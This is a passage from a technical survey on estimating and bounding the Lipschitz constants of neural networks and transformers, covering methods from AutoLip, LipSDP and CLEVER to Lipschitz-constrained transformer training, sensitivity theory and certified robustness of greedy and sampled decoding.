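The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. AutoLip, the version by Scaman and Virmaux, uses the network's weights and graph of operations to bound the derivative of each operation, then multiplies the bounds along chains and adds them where branches meet. For a plain ReLU network, the result is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, AutoLip gave a bound of 36.2 million.

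Power iteration is a standard method for computing each spectral norm. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transposed matrix, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns toward the direction that the matrix stretches most. The resulting estimate approaches the norm from below, although Luo and colleagues call it an upper-bound estimate. They state that the error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the matrix's largest and second-largest stretching factors. If the ratio is 0.99, more than a third of the error remains after a hundred steps. The product of these norms is therefore a proven upper bound only if each norm includes an allowance for the remaining error.

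The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, can be computed without iteration and is never smaller than the spectral norm, but using it makes the bound much looser. For a ten-layer network with 20 units per layer, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a bound of 19,248 from spectral norms and 7.3 million from Frobenius norms.

### Why the product is loose

Layers that undo each other's stretching make the product too large, and the excess multiplies with depth. For example, let two layers multiply their inputs by

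$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But $W_2 W_1$ is the identity matrix, whose norm is 1. Ten such pairs in a row still leave every vector unchanged, while the product of the norms is $10^{20}$. Adding a ReLU after each layer changes neither the network's Lipschitz constant, which is 1, nor the product of the norms.

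Scaman and Virmaux trace part of the excess in practice to neighboring layers whose most stretched directions do not line up. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that a ReLU layer can raise their overlap to at most $1/\pi$, about 0.32, by turning off the units whose contributions cancel the others. If every layer had a single dominant direction and these directions were random, the product would be too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each ReLU layer, or about 97 for five linear layers with four ReLU layers between them. This is an idealized case, because trained layers usually stretch several directions strongly and their directions are not independent.

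SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, uses this effect to improve the bound. It splits the product into one factor for each pair of neighboring layers and finds the on-off pattern between them that gives the largest norm. An exhaustive search is practical only up to about 20 units per layer. For larger layers they used a greedy search, which stayed within 1% of the exact answer where they could compare the two. Their tables list the greedy result among the upper bounds. But a greedy search can miss the largest norm, so the result may be below the true constant, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). For AlexNet, the greedy search gave 5.45 million, about a sixth of the AutoLip figure. Scaman and Virmaux left open how close either number is to the true constant.

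### Semidefinite programs

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected network by analyzing all its layers together. It takes the network's weights and solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices for which solvers can find the global optimum.

The method replaces each activation function by an inequality. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by $u$. Let $v_i$ be the resulting change in the output of hidden unit $i$. A ReLU never reverses a change and never enlarges it, so

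$$v_i\left((W_1 u)_i - v_i\right) \ge 0.$$

LipSDP then looks for nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$, one per unit, and the smallest $\rho$ for which

$$\|W_2 v\|^2 - \rho\,\|u\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i v_i\left((W_1 u)_i - v_i\right) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } u, v.$$

In the real network the sum cannot be negative, so the inequality implies $\|W_2 v\|^2 \le \rho\,\|u\|^2$, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a Lipschitz bound. For the two diagonal matrices above, the multipliers 0.01 and 100 satisfy the condition with $\rho = 1$, because the left side becomes $-(u_1 - 0.1v_1)^2 - (u_2 - 10v_2)^2$, which is never positive. LipSDP finds the true constant of 1, while the product of norms gives 100.

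A second version adds multipliers for pairs of units, and Fazlyab and colleagues report that its results almost coincide with lower estimates of the constant. But the extra inequality it relies on is false for ReLU. Suppose the input of one unit rises from 0 to 1, so its output also rises by 1, while the input of another rises from −2 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The first unit's output minus the second's then rises by 1, while the same difference between their inputs falls by 1, which the inequality rules out. Only the version with separate multipliers for each unit gives a guarantee, and the close agreement of the paired version doesn't show that a guarantee can be that tight.

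The main obstacle is size, because LipSDP's central matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on random networks and on small classifiers for handwritten digits and iris flowers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that most blocks of the matrix are zero to split the one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. This loses no accuracy and saves the most time in deep networks. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP and its variants as much less scalable than the product of norms.

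LipSDP's derivation does not cover attention in transformers, because it relies on fixed matrices between the activation functions. Softmax satisfies an inequality of the required kind, but attention multiplies the softmax weights by values that also depend on the input.

### Upper bounds near one input

Certifying one input requires a bound only in a small region around it, where many ReLU units cannot switch between on and off. Fast-Lip, a 2018 method that Luo and colleagues describe, takes a ReLU network, an input and a radius. It first propagates ranges of possible values through the network. For example, if a unit computes $a - 2b$ and both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, its value lies between −2 and 1. The ranges show which units are always on, always off or undecided within the region.

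The method then bounds each coordinate of the gradient. Suppose four hidden units could contribute 2, 5, 1 and −4 to one coordinate. If the first is always on, the second always off and the others undecided, the coordinate lies between $2 - 4 = -2$ and $2 + 1 = 3$, so its size is at most 3. If all four were undecided, it could be as large as 8. With a larger radius, more units become undecided and this advantage disappears. The method mainly passes ranges and sums through the weight matrices, which takes far less computation than searching through all on/off patterns. It is specific to ReLU networks, although related techniques have verified small text classifiers.

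A bound on the Jacobian at one input is weaker than a bound over a region around it. The attention bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* depends on the attention weights, which change with the context. Yudin and colleagues use it to derive JaSMin, a training penalty that makes the layer less sensitive by reducing the norm of the softmax Jacobian. The penalty acts on the training texts. To certify any other context against a change of a given size, we would need a bound that holds at that context and at every point between it and the changed one.

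### Sampling and power iteration

The simplest way to estimate the constant from below is to compute gradients at random inputs and keep the largest. This scales to any network whose gradients can be computed, but it can miss narrow regions of high sensitivity. In the earlier example of attention over the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is 6,667 when the first token is 0 but below 0.5 when it is 0.1. Ten random values of that token between −1 and 1 could easily miss the steep region around 0.

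Differentiation software can also compute too large a slope. Jordan and Dimakis note that $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The machine learning library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 there. They prove that almost no choice of weights leads to this kind of error.

Power iteration also works on the Jacobian of a whole network at one input. The software computes how a small step in a random direction $v$ changes the output, which gives $Jv$, and passes the result backward through the network to get $J^\top J v$. After rescaling, this becomes the next $v$. The length of $Jv$ approaches the local constant from below. Each round takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass, and the software never has to store the Jacobian, which would have about 151 million entries for 16 tokens of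 768 coordinates each.

Power iteration converges slowly when a matrix stretches several directions almost equally. Farid had this problem with a related matrix, the second derivatives of a training loss. Its largest eigenvalues were close together and changed order at every training step, so starting power iteration from the previous step's vector gave too low an estimate of the largest one.

### CLEVER and masked gradients

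CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses sampled gradients to estimate the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between a classifier's score for the chosen class and its score for a rival. It samples batches of random points in a ball of a given radius around the input, computes the gradient of the gap at each point, and records the largest norm in each batch. Using extreme-value theory, it fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima and takes that end as the constant. Dividing the gap at the input by this constant gives an estimate of how far the input can move before the decision changes. CLEVER computes only one gradient per sampled point, so it is practical for networks much larger than LipMIP can handle.

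*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how CLEVER can fail. In its example, a model rounds every input coordinate up to a multiple of 1/255 and then applies an ordinary, sensitive network. The rounding barely affects the network's decisions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore treats the model as constant and rates it as extremely robust.

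A rounding function jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the theory behind CLEVER excludes it. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps cover one millionth of the range of a single coordinate, 100,000 random values have about a 90% chance of all missing them. The estimate is then still wrong because it misses the ramps' slope of a million, which is why Goodfellow warned against treating an estimate of a bound as a bound.

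*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that widely scattered samples will probably fall outside regions where gradients are masked. It acknowledged that layers without usable derivatives remain a concern. These points suggest that accidental failure is less likely in ordinary networks, but they don't address Goodfellow's other complaint, that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails, so a user cannot tell from a good score whether the network is robust.

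### How far apart the two sides lie

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks of different depths and compared the product of layer norms with the largest gradient they could find. The fully connected networks had only two input coordinates, so the largest gradient on a fine grid was close to the true constant. For the convolutional networks, which classified images of handwritten digits, a random search probably underestimated the constant.

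| Network | Product of layer norms | Lower estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Fully connected, 7 layers | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 | about 1,100 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 108 | about 42,000 |

The ratio of the bound to the grid value grows quickly with depth. SeqLip lowered the bound for the ten-layer fully connected network to 2,463, which is still about 144 times the grid value.

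Farid made a comparable measurement on transformers from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). He tested eleven checkpoints of a model with 70 million parameters and 6 layers, and six of a model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. For eight prompts of 16 tokens, he used power iteration to estimate how much each layer, and the whole stack of layers, can stretch a small disturbance to all the token vectors.

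Training made the individual layers more sensitive. After correcting for the growth of the vectors, the average layer of the smaller model stretched its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 2 before training and about 10 afterwards. In the larger model, the factor rose from 1.8 to 8.8. The sensitivity of the full stack of layers changed much less, and in the smaller model it settled within the first 3% of training.

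Farid measures alignment by dividing the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching factor by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' factors. The ratio is 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. The ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. These averages imply roughly the following factors, without the correction for growth.

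| Model | Product of layer factors | Whole stack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, untrained | 2,400 | 190 | 13 |
| 70 million parameters, trained | 10⁸ | 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 160 million parameters, untrained | 32,000 | 220 | 150 |
| 160 million parameters, trained | 5 × 10¹³ | 10³ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

A trained layer of the larger model can stretch some direction about 14-fold, but the stack averages a factor of only 1.8 per layer. During training, the product of the layer constants grew more than a billionfold, while the measured sensitivity grew about fivefold. The product is therefore a poor guide to how training changes a transformer's sensitivity.

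Farid compared the layers and the stack on the same prompts, so his ratios measure only the effect of misaligned directions. A global bound must also assume the worst possible input at every layer, such as a token with almost no variance entering a normalization step. Bounds for whole transformers can therefore be far larger than those in the table, and one in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* reaches $10^{264}$.

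Farid's values are estimates from below, made on two small models with short prompts, so they cannot prove that a transformer is only moderately sensitive. They do rule out contraction across the layers in Euclidean distance, since some small disturbances on these prompts grow about a thousandfold between the first layer and the last.

### Estimates presented as guarantees

*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) uses power iteration to verify a safety constraint that limits the product of a data term and the local Lipschitz constant of a language model. Power iteration estimates the constant from below, so it cannot verify an upper limit. For example, if the limit is 6, the true value is 8 and the estimate is 5, the check passes even though the model violates the constraint.

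The printed algorithm's loop is also faulty because it multiplies only by the transposed Jacobian and never by the Jacobian itself, so it may not find the most stretched direction. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(3y, x)$ has norm 3, but two rounds of the loop bring any starting vector back to itself. After an even number of rounds, the estimate can therefore be anything from 1 to 3, depending on the random start.

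*LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes a system that saves computing time by answering some queries with substitutes for a language model. The system calculates a Lipschitz bound $\Lambda$ for the transformer from its weights and uses it to certify that every substitute's output stays close to the model's. Magarshak restricts the claim to typical inputs, because unusual ones could violate an assumption about normalization, and recommends calibrating the system on real data.

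A more basic gap is that the theorem behind the certificate counts only the distance between the first pair of tokens that differ between two prompts. For "Please delete the report" and "Kindly keep every backup", it counts the distance between "Please" and "Kindly" and ignores the later words. The proof follows the disturbance from that first position and assumes that no other token has changed.

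Even if the bound were correct, the certificate would guarantee very little, because a substitute that gave one fixed answer to every prompt would pass. The certificate requires the permitted error to exceed $2\Lambda C$, where $C$ is the largest distance between any two token embeddings. By the same theorem, the model's outputs for any two prompts differ by at most $\Lambda C$.

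## Training transformers with a small Lipschitz constant

Ordinary training does not limit a transformer's Lipschitz bound, but developers can choose a limit in advance and keep the network within it throughout training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with up to 145 million parameters and measured how much the limit reduced accuracy.

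Like Emadi, they define the distance between two contexts as the largest change in any token's vector. They measure each change by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. Their bounds cover the computation from the embeddings to the logits.

### Capping the weights

A matrix stretches each of several perpendicular directions by its own factor, called a singular value. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. Training changes the weights at every step, so it also has to enforce any cap on this norm at every step.

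The simplest method, spectral normalization, divides the whole matrix by its norm and so shrinks the small singular values along with the large ones. Newhouse and colleagues designed a more selective method, the spectral soft cap. It applies two polynomials in turn to every singular value $x$:

$$p_1(x) = x - \alpha x^3, \qquad p_2(x) = x + \alpha x^3.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 barely changes. The product $WW^\top W$ cubes all the singular values at once, so there is no need to compute them separately.

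The strength $\alpha$ must be large enough to undo the growth from one training step. AdamW, the usual optimizer, sets no fixed limit on that growth. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so the update's norm cannot exceed the learning rate $\eta$. A matrix whose norm is at the cap $\sigma_{\max}$ can then grow to a norm of at most $\sigma_{\max} + \eta$ in one step, and the method solves for the smallest $\alpha$ that brings the norm back to $\sigma_{\max}$. For a cap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, $\alpha$ is about 0.058.

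With Muon, ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $1 - \lambda\eta$ at each step, also strictly limits the weight norm. The norm $w$ stops growing when $w(1 - \lambda\eta) + \eta = w$, which happens at $w = 1/\lambda$, so a decay of 0.1 keeps the norm below 10. In 2,400 small training runs on images and Shakespeare's text, both weight decay and spectral normalization reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW.

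In the largest experiments, a fast approximation of spectral normalization let norms exceed the cap by around 10%. A proof would therefore have to use upper bounds on the actual norms instead of the intended cap.

### Changing the architecture

Capped weights are not enough, because residual connections, attention and layer normalization can each amplify a disturbance. Even if every block had a constant of only 1, the usual sum $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$ would double the bound each time, giving $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, after 24 residual connections. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average:

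$$\tfrac{23}{24}\,x + \tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathrm{block}(x).$$

The whole stack now has Lipschitz constant 1 if every block does, and even if every block has constant 2, the bound after 24 connections is about 2.7.

The transformers' attention layers divide the dot product of query and key by the number of coordinates $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. This gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as no query, key or value has an RMS size above 1. Because the same token vector supplies all three, the layers also multiply the result by 1/3. The transformers omit layer normalization and divide the activation function GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, by its steepest slope of 1.1289.

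### The bound, layer by layer

The calculation makes two passes through the network. The first bounds the size of the activations, the vectors passed between layers, which start with an RMS size of at most 1. The MLP, which transforms each vector separately, can multiply a vector's size by at most the product of its two weight matrices' norms, divided by 1.1289. For attention, the limit is the product of the norms of the value and output matrices, because averaging the value vectors cannot make them larger.

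The second pass bounds the sensitivity. If the network has bound $L$ before a residual connection and the block has bound $L_{\mathrm{block}}$, the new bound is

$$\tfrac{23}{24}\,L + \tfrac{1}{24}\,L\,L_{\mathrm{block}}.$$

For attention, $L_{\mathrm{block}}$ contains the factor $\max(1, \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|))$, where $\|v\|$, $\|q\|$ and $\|k\|$ are the largest possible norms of the values, queries and keys. All three grow with the activations, so the attention bound grows with the square of the activation bound.

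(The published formula for the other step's sensitivity divides by 1.1289 once too often, since the rescaled GeLU already has constant 1. Correcting it would raise the final bound by about 6% when all norms are 1, and by a factor of at most 4.3 in general.)

With all caps at 1, activations never exceed size 1 and depth adds almost nothing to the bound of 10, most of which comes from multiplying the final logits by 8. With a cap of 16, the two matrices of one step can enlarge a vector 227-fold, which the weighted average reduces to about 10.4. Over twelve such steps, the activation bound passes $10^{12}$ even without the growth from attention. Attention then squares this number, and the bound for the whole network reaches $10^{264}$, an average factor of $10^{11}$ per residual connection.

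### Accuracy under a bound

On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a larger public baseline that may not have been well tuned. Internet text was much harder. For that test, the models predicted whole tokens, and Newhouse and colleagues compared them with a heavily optimized version of GPT-2.

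| Model with 145 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight cap 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight cap 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight cap 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline required an enormous Lipschitz bound and four times as many training tokens. The caps replaced the usual stabilizers, since the same architecture failed to train when it had neither layer normalization nor caps.

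A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ gives no useful certificate. With a margin of 10 between the top two logits, the certified radius would be around $10^{-263}$ or less, far below any rounding error. The measured activations indicate that the bound is extremely loose, since the calculation allows activations above $10^{12}$ but the largest entry in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

A model with small activations can still be highly sensitive to its input. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The batch also contained ordinary text rather than worst-case inputs. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure the Jacobians of these language models, so the models' true Lipschitz constants are unknown. We can't tell whether the accurate model needs to be more sensitive than the one with a bound of 10 or only has a larger bound.

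The accuracy figures also need care because rescaling a model's logits can shrink its Lipschitz constant without changing its accuracy. Dividing all logits of the last model by $10^{263}$ would lower its bound to 10 and leave its top token unchanged. The margins would shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius would stay the same. The trade-off in the table therefore applies to one way of building and training a model, with the logits left at their natural scale, and other models with a bound of 10 could exceed 21.2% accuracy.

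### LipsFormer and larger successors

The earlier *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced each part of an image transformer that makes a small Lipschitz constant hard to achieve. Its CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Its attention rescales queries, keys and values to nearly unit length, and its residual connections multiply each block's output by a small learned factor that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. The model reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, without the usual gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training.

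Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training and guaranteed its Lipschitz bound only at initialization. Newhouse and colleagues retrained LipsFormer on internet text with Muon, and it reached 30.1% accuracy with a bound of about $10^{130}$. Their own model with weight cap 8 had a higher accuracy and a smaller bound. The LipsFormer bound is probably too low for long texts, because the underlying theorem contains the factor $N(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, but the calculation set $N$ to 128, the size of an attention head. With 1,024 tokens, this factor would be about 64 times as large in every attention layer.

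Work in 2026 applied spectral caps to much larger models. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the norms of hidden weight matrices in models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps and averaged 56.4% on eight test measures, against 54.8% for AdamW. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) limits weight norms indirectly by clipping the singular values of updates, and tests this on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

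These results show that capping individual matrices need not reduce accuracy. They don't extend the network-wide bounds to larger scale, because Xie and colleagues kept two normalization steps whose gain the weight caps do not limit. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled Lipschitz image classifiers to a billion parameters, but without attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

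In principle, a low constant need not restrict what a transformer can compute beyond the restriction in the constant itself. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, built layers that subtract a matched correction:

$$x - \tau W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 2/\|W\|^2.$$

This layer takes one step of gradient descent on a convex function and never increases the distance between two inputs. In one dimension with $W = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, it computes $-|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, although adding the constants of its two parts gives a bound of 3. Networks that combine such layers with similar attention layers can approximate, on a bounded region, any function whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in the current token and finite in the rest of the context. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist,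 but not that training would find them.

### Whether language requires a large constant

A transformer with a small Lipschitz constant can still respond to a "not" that reverses an instruction, because a one-word change is a large step in the space of embeddings. In the model with a bound of 10, every embedding has RMS size 1, so two embeddings in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart. Changing "do now delete the file" to "do not delete the file" may therefore move the logits by up to 14. The logits cannot be much larger than 8, so two sets of logits are never much more than 16 apart. The bound therefore permits almost any reversal and gives almost no protection against a changed word.

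The conditions that give attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 are more restrictive. If queries and keys have size at most 1, every attention score lies between −1 and 1, so one token can receive at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. Among 1,000 tokens, a single token such as "not" can therefore receive at most about 0.7% of the weight. This limit may be one reason for the low accuracy of the model with weight cap 1, though Newhouse and colleagues did not test that explanation.

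To give one token half the attention weight among $n$ tokens, a layer must score it $\ln(n-1)$ above the others. If tokens and values have size at most 1, the inequalities Newhouse and colleagues use to bound attention give this layer a Lipschitz constant of about $1 + \ln(n-1)$, before the factor of 1/3. This is 7.9 for 1,000 tokens and 12.5 for 100,000. A single layer therefore needs only a modest constant to find one decisive word in a long context.

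The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured. Furuya and colleagues treat the context as a distribution of tokens, so a change to one of $n$ tokens is scaled by $1/n$. Under that distance, the constant must grow in proportion to $n$ for a one-token change to have the same effect at every context length.

### Functions that transformers find hard to learn

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses a different measure, called sensitivity. For a function that returns yes or no for a string of $n$ bits, the sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes this measure as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. Averaged over all strings, the sensitivity is $n$ for PARITY, which returns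 yes if the number of ones is even. It is about $\sqrt{n}$ for MAJORITY, which returns yes if there are more ones than zeros, and 1 for FIRST, which returns the first bit.

Earlier work had shown that, in a transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalization, one changed bit alters the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. Layer normalization can amplify this small difference. Hahn and Rofin proved that sensitive functions depend on such help:

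$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Blowup}^2] \ge \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of attention heads, and Blowup is a bound on the combined gain of all layer normalizations. For PARITY the right side grows like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so longer inputs need larger weights or a larger gain from layer normalization. Training with an enforced Lipschitz constant limits the size of the weights and removes the gain from layer normalization.

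Hahn and Rofin's second theorem explains why even ordinary transformers rarely learn PARITY. If a transformer computes it on very long inputs, an arbitrarily small random change to the weights destroys the solution, so training would have to land on an isolated point. To test this, they trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. The solutions for PARITY became steadily more fragile with length, while those for MAJORITY and FIRST stayed far more robust. The theorem applies only in the limit of very long inputs and only to encoders, which read the whole input without a causal mask, so it doesn't directly apply to text generators.

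An instruction with one decisive "not" resembles FIRST more than PARITY, and transformers learn FIRST well. PARITY resembles a long chain of negations, each of which reverses the meaning of the whole. Real tasks seem to lie between these extremes. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimates sensitivity as the number of separate parts of a text that could each change its label if replaced by plausible alternatives. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", replacing "gorgeous" left the review positive in all ten samples. Across 15 tasks, sensitivity was higher for demanding ones, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, than for simple text classification.

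Hahn and colleagues also related this count, the sensitivity, to the Lipschitz constant. If a classifier averages the feature vectors of single words, each of length at most 1, and applies a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ to the average, its sensitivity is at most $2L^2$, however long the text. For $L = 2$ the limit is 8, so even this simple model could respond to several separate parts of a text without a very large constant.

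These results give no reason to think that a useful language model must have a Lipschitz constant near $10^{264}$. The functions that require the most sensitivity are ones that ordinary transformers already struggle to learn. A model with a low constant still needs to be able to focus on a few decisive words, and the model with a bound of 10 may be too constrained to do so. Nobody has yet trained a model with a small proven bound that matches an ordinary model's accuracy on internet text.

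A model can also compute a sensitive function by writing down intermediate results. For PARITY, it can write the parity so far after each bit of the string. Each new result depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays bounded at any length. Hahn and Rofin found that solutions of this kind remained robust even at lengths of around 300. Flipping any input bit still flips the final answer, so a language model can produce a highly sensitive result over many generated steps even if each step has low sensitivity.

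## From small changes in logits to changes in text

At each step, the sampler turns the network's logits, which vary continuously, into a single token. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the logits either leaves the text unchanged or replaces a whole token. Under random sampling, it slightly changes the probability of every possible text. Guarantees are possible in both cases, but they weaken as the text gets longer.

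### The margin certificate for greedy decoding

For a network with Lipschitz bound $L$ and a top token that leads by a margin $M$, the certified radius is $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ in Euclidean distance. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the disturbance lowers the top logit, raises the runner-up by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged. Brau and colleagues give the same certificate for other norms, with a different factor. If we only know that no logit moves by more than $\delta$, the factor is 2, so the top token cannot lose its lead while $2\delta < M$.

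The certificate extends to a whole text decoded greedily. If the first token stays the same, both runs append it, and the same argument applies to the second token. The certified radius of the text is the smallest radius at any of its tokens, so one near tie between the top two logits leaves the whole text with a very small radius. At an exact tie the radius is zero, however small $L$ is.

Near ties between the top two tokens are common. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) reports margins for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the first token of its answers to 500 short questions. The median margin was 2.31, which makes the top token about ten times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 1. But a tenth of the margins were 0.35 or less, and 39 of the 500 were below 0.25. Even with a Lipschitz constant of 10, the certified radius would be only 0.16 at the median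 margin and 0.025 at a margin of 0.35.

If margins below 0.25 were equally common at later tokens, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 78 of them, and the smallest would determine the radius for the whole answer.

### Certified radius and the distance between tokens

A certificate on embeddings covers every point within the certified radius, but very few of those points correspond to text. Replacing one token with another moves the input by at least the distance between their embeddings. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the region contains no other text of the same length, so the certificate covers no change of wording.

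Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified transformers against changes of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in every coordinate of every token. They also measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, to its nearest neighbor, taking the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The larger certified radius, 0.002, is therefore 7% of the change needed for the closest token swap in the vocabulary and 2% of the change needed to swap a typical token for its nearest neighbor.

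For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified the next token against all other tokens for 20 of 50 inputs at a radius of 0.002. When they compared the top token with only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, they certified 45, so most failures came from tokens that the model would hardly ever choose. These results are weaker than full proofs because the method estimates one error term from samples and doubles it as a safety margin.

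Such certificates still cover direct changes to the vectors, such as small numerical errors or edits by an attacker who can change embeddings instead of words. An ordinary change of wording is much harder to cover. At a margin of 2.31, a certificate covers a swap between two unrelated embeddings of length 1 only if the whole network has a Lipschitz constant below 1.16.

A small margin can prevent certification even in a model that contracts. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained a small classifier for toxic comments whose internal state contracts at every word. A radius of $10^{-4}$ in each coordinate was well below the average distance between a word and the same word missing one letter. A radius of $10^{-3}$ was large enough to cover the closest pairs of synonyms, but the score could then move by 0.11 to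 0.18 for most examples. Correctly flagged toxic comments scored only 0.14 above the threshold on average, so many of them could no longer be certified.

Thapliyal calls the comparison with typos and synonyms a heuristic, partly because the certificate allows every word's embedding to change at once, while a typo changes only one word. More generally, the distance between embeddings does not measure difference in meaning. Words that fit the same contexts, such as "increase" and "decrease", often have similar embeddings, although exchanging them can reverse an instruction. But "please delete the file" and "kindly remove this document" ask for nearly the same thing and share almost no words. A radius large enough to cover both requests would probably also cover many changes that should alter the agent's behavior.

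### How much one sampled token can change

A near tie matters less at a nonzero temperature. Two tied tokens have equal probabilities, and a slight shift in their logits makes those probabilities only slightly unequal. Suppose a disturbance moves every logit by at most $\delta$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token distributions before and after it.

Let $A$ be the set of tokens whose probability rises, with total probability $P$ before and $Q$ after. The total variation distance is then $Q - P$. At worst, the disturbance raises every logit in $A$ by $\delta$ and lowers all the others by $\delta$. This multiplies the odds of $A$ by $e^{2\delta/T}$, so

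$$\frac{Q}{1-Q} \le e^{2\delta/T}\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The difference $Q - P$ is largest when $P$ and $Q$ lie equally far below and above one half. Solving for that case gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \tanh\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2T}\right) \le \frac{\delta}{2T}.$$

Wu and Xu prove this bound, and *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) contains an equivalent one. A two-token vocabulary can reach the bound exactly, so no better bound of this kind exists. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, no event's probability can change by more than 5 percentage points. As $T$ approaches zero, the bound approaches 1, which matches greedy decoding, where a tiny shift in the logits can change which token is chosen.

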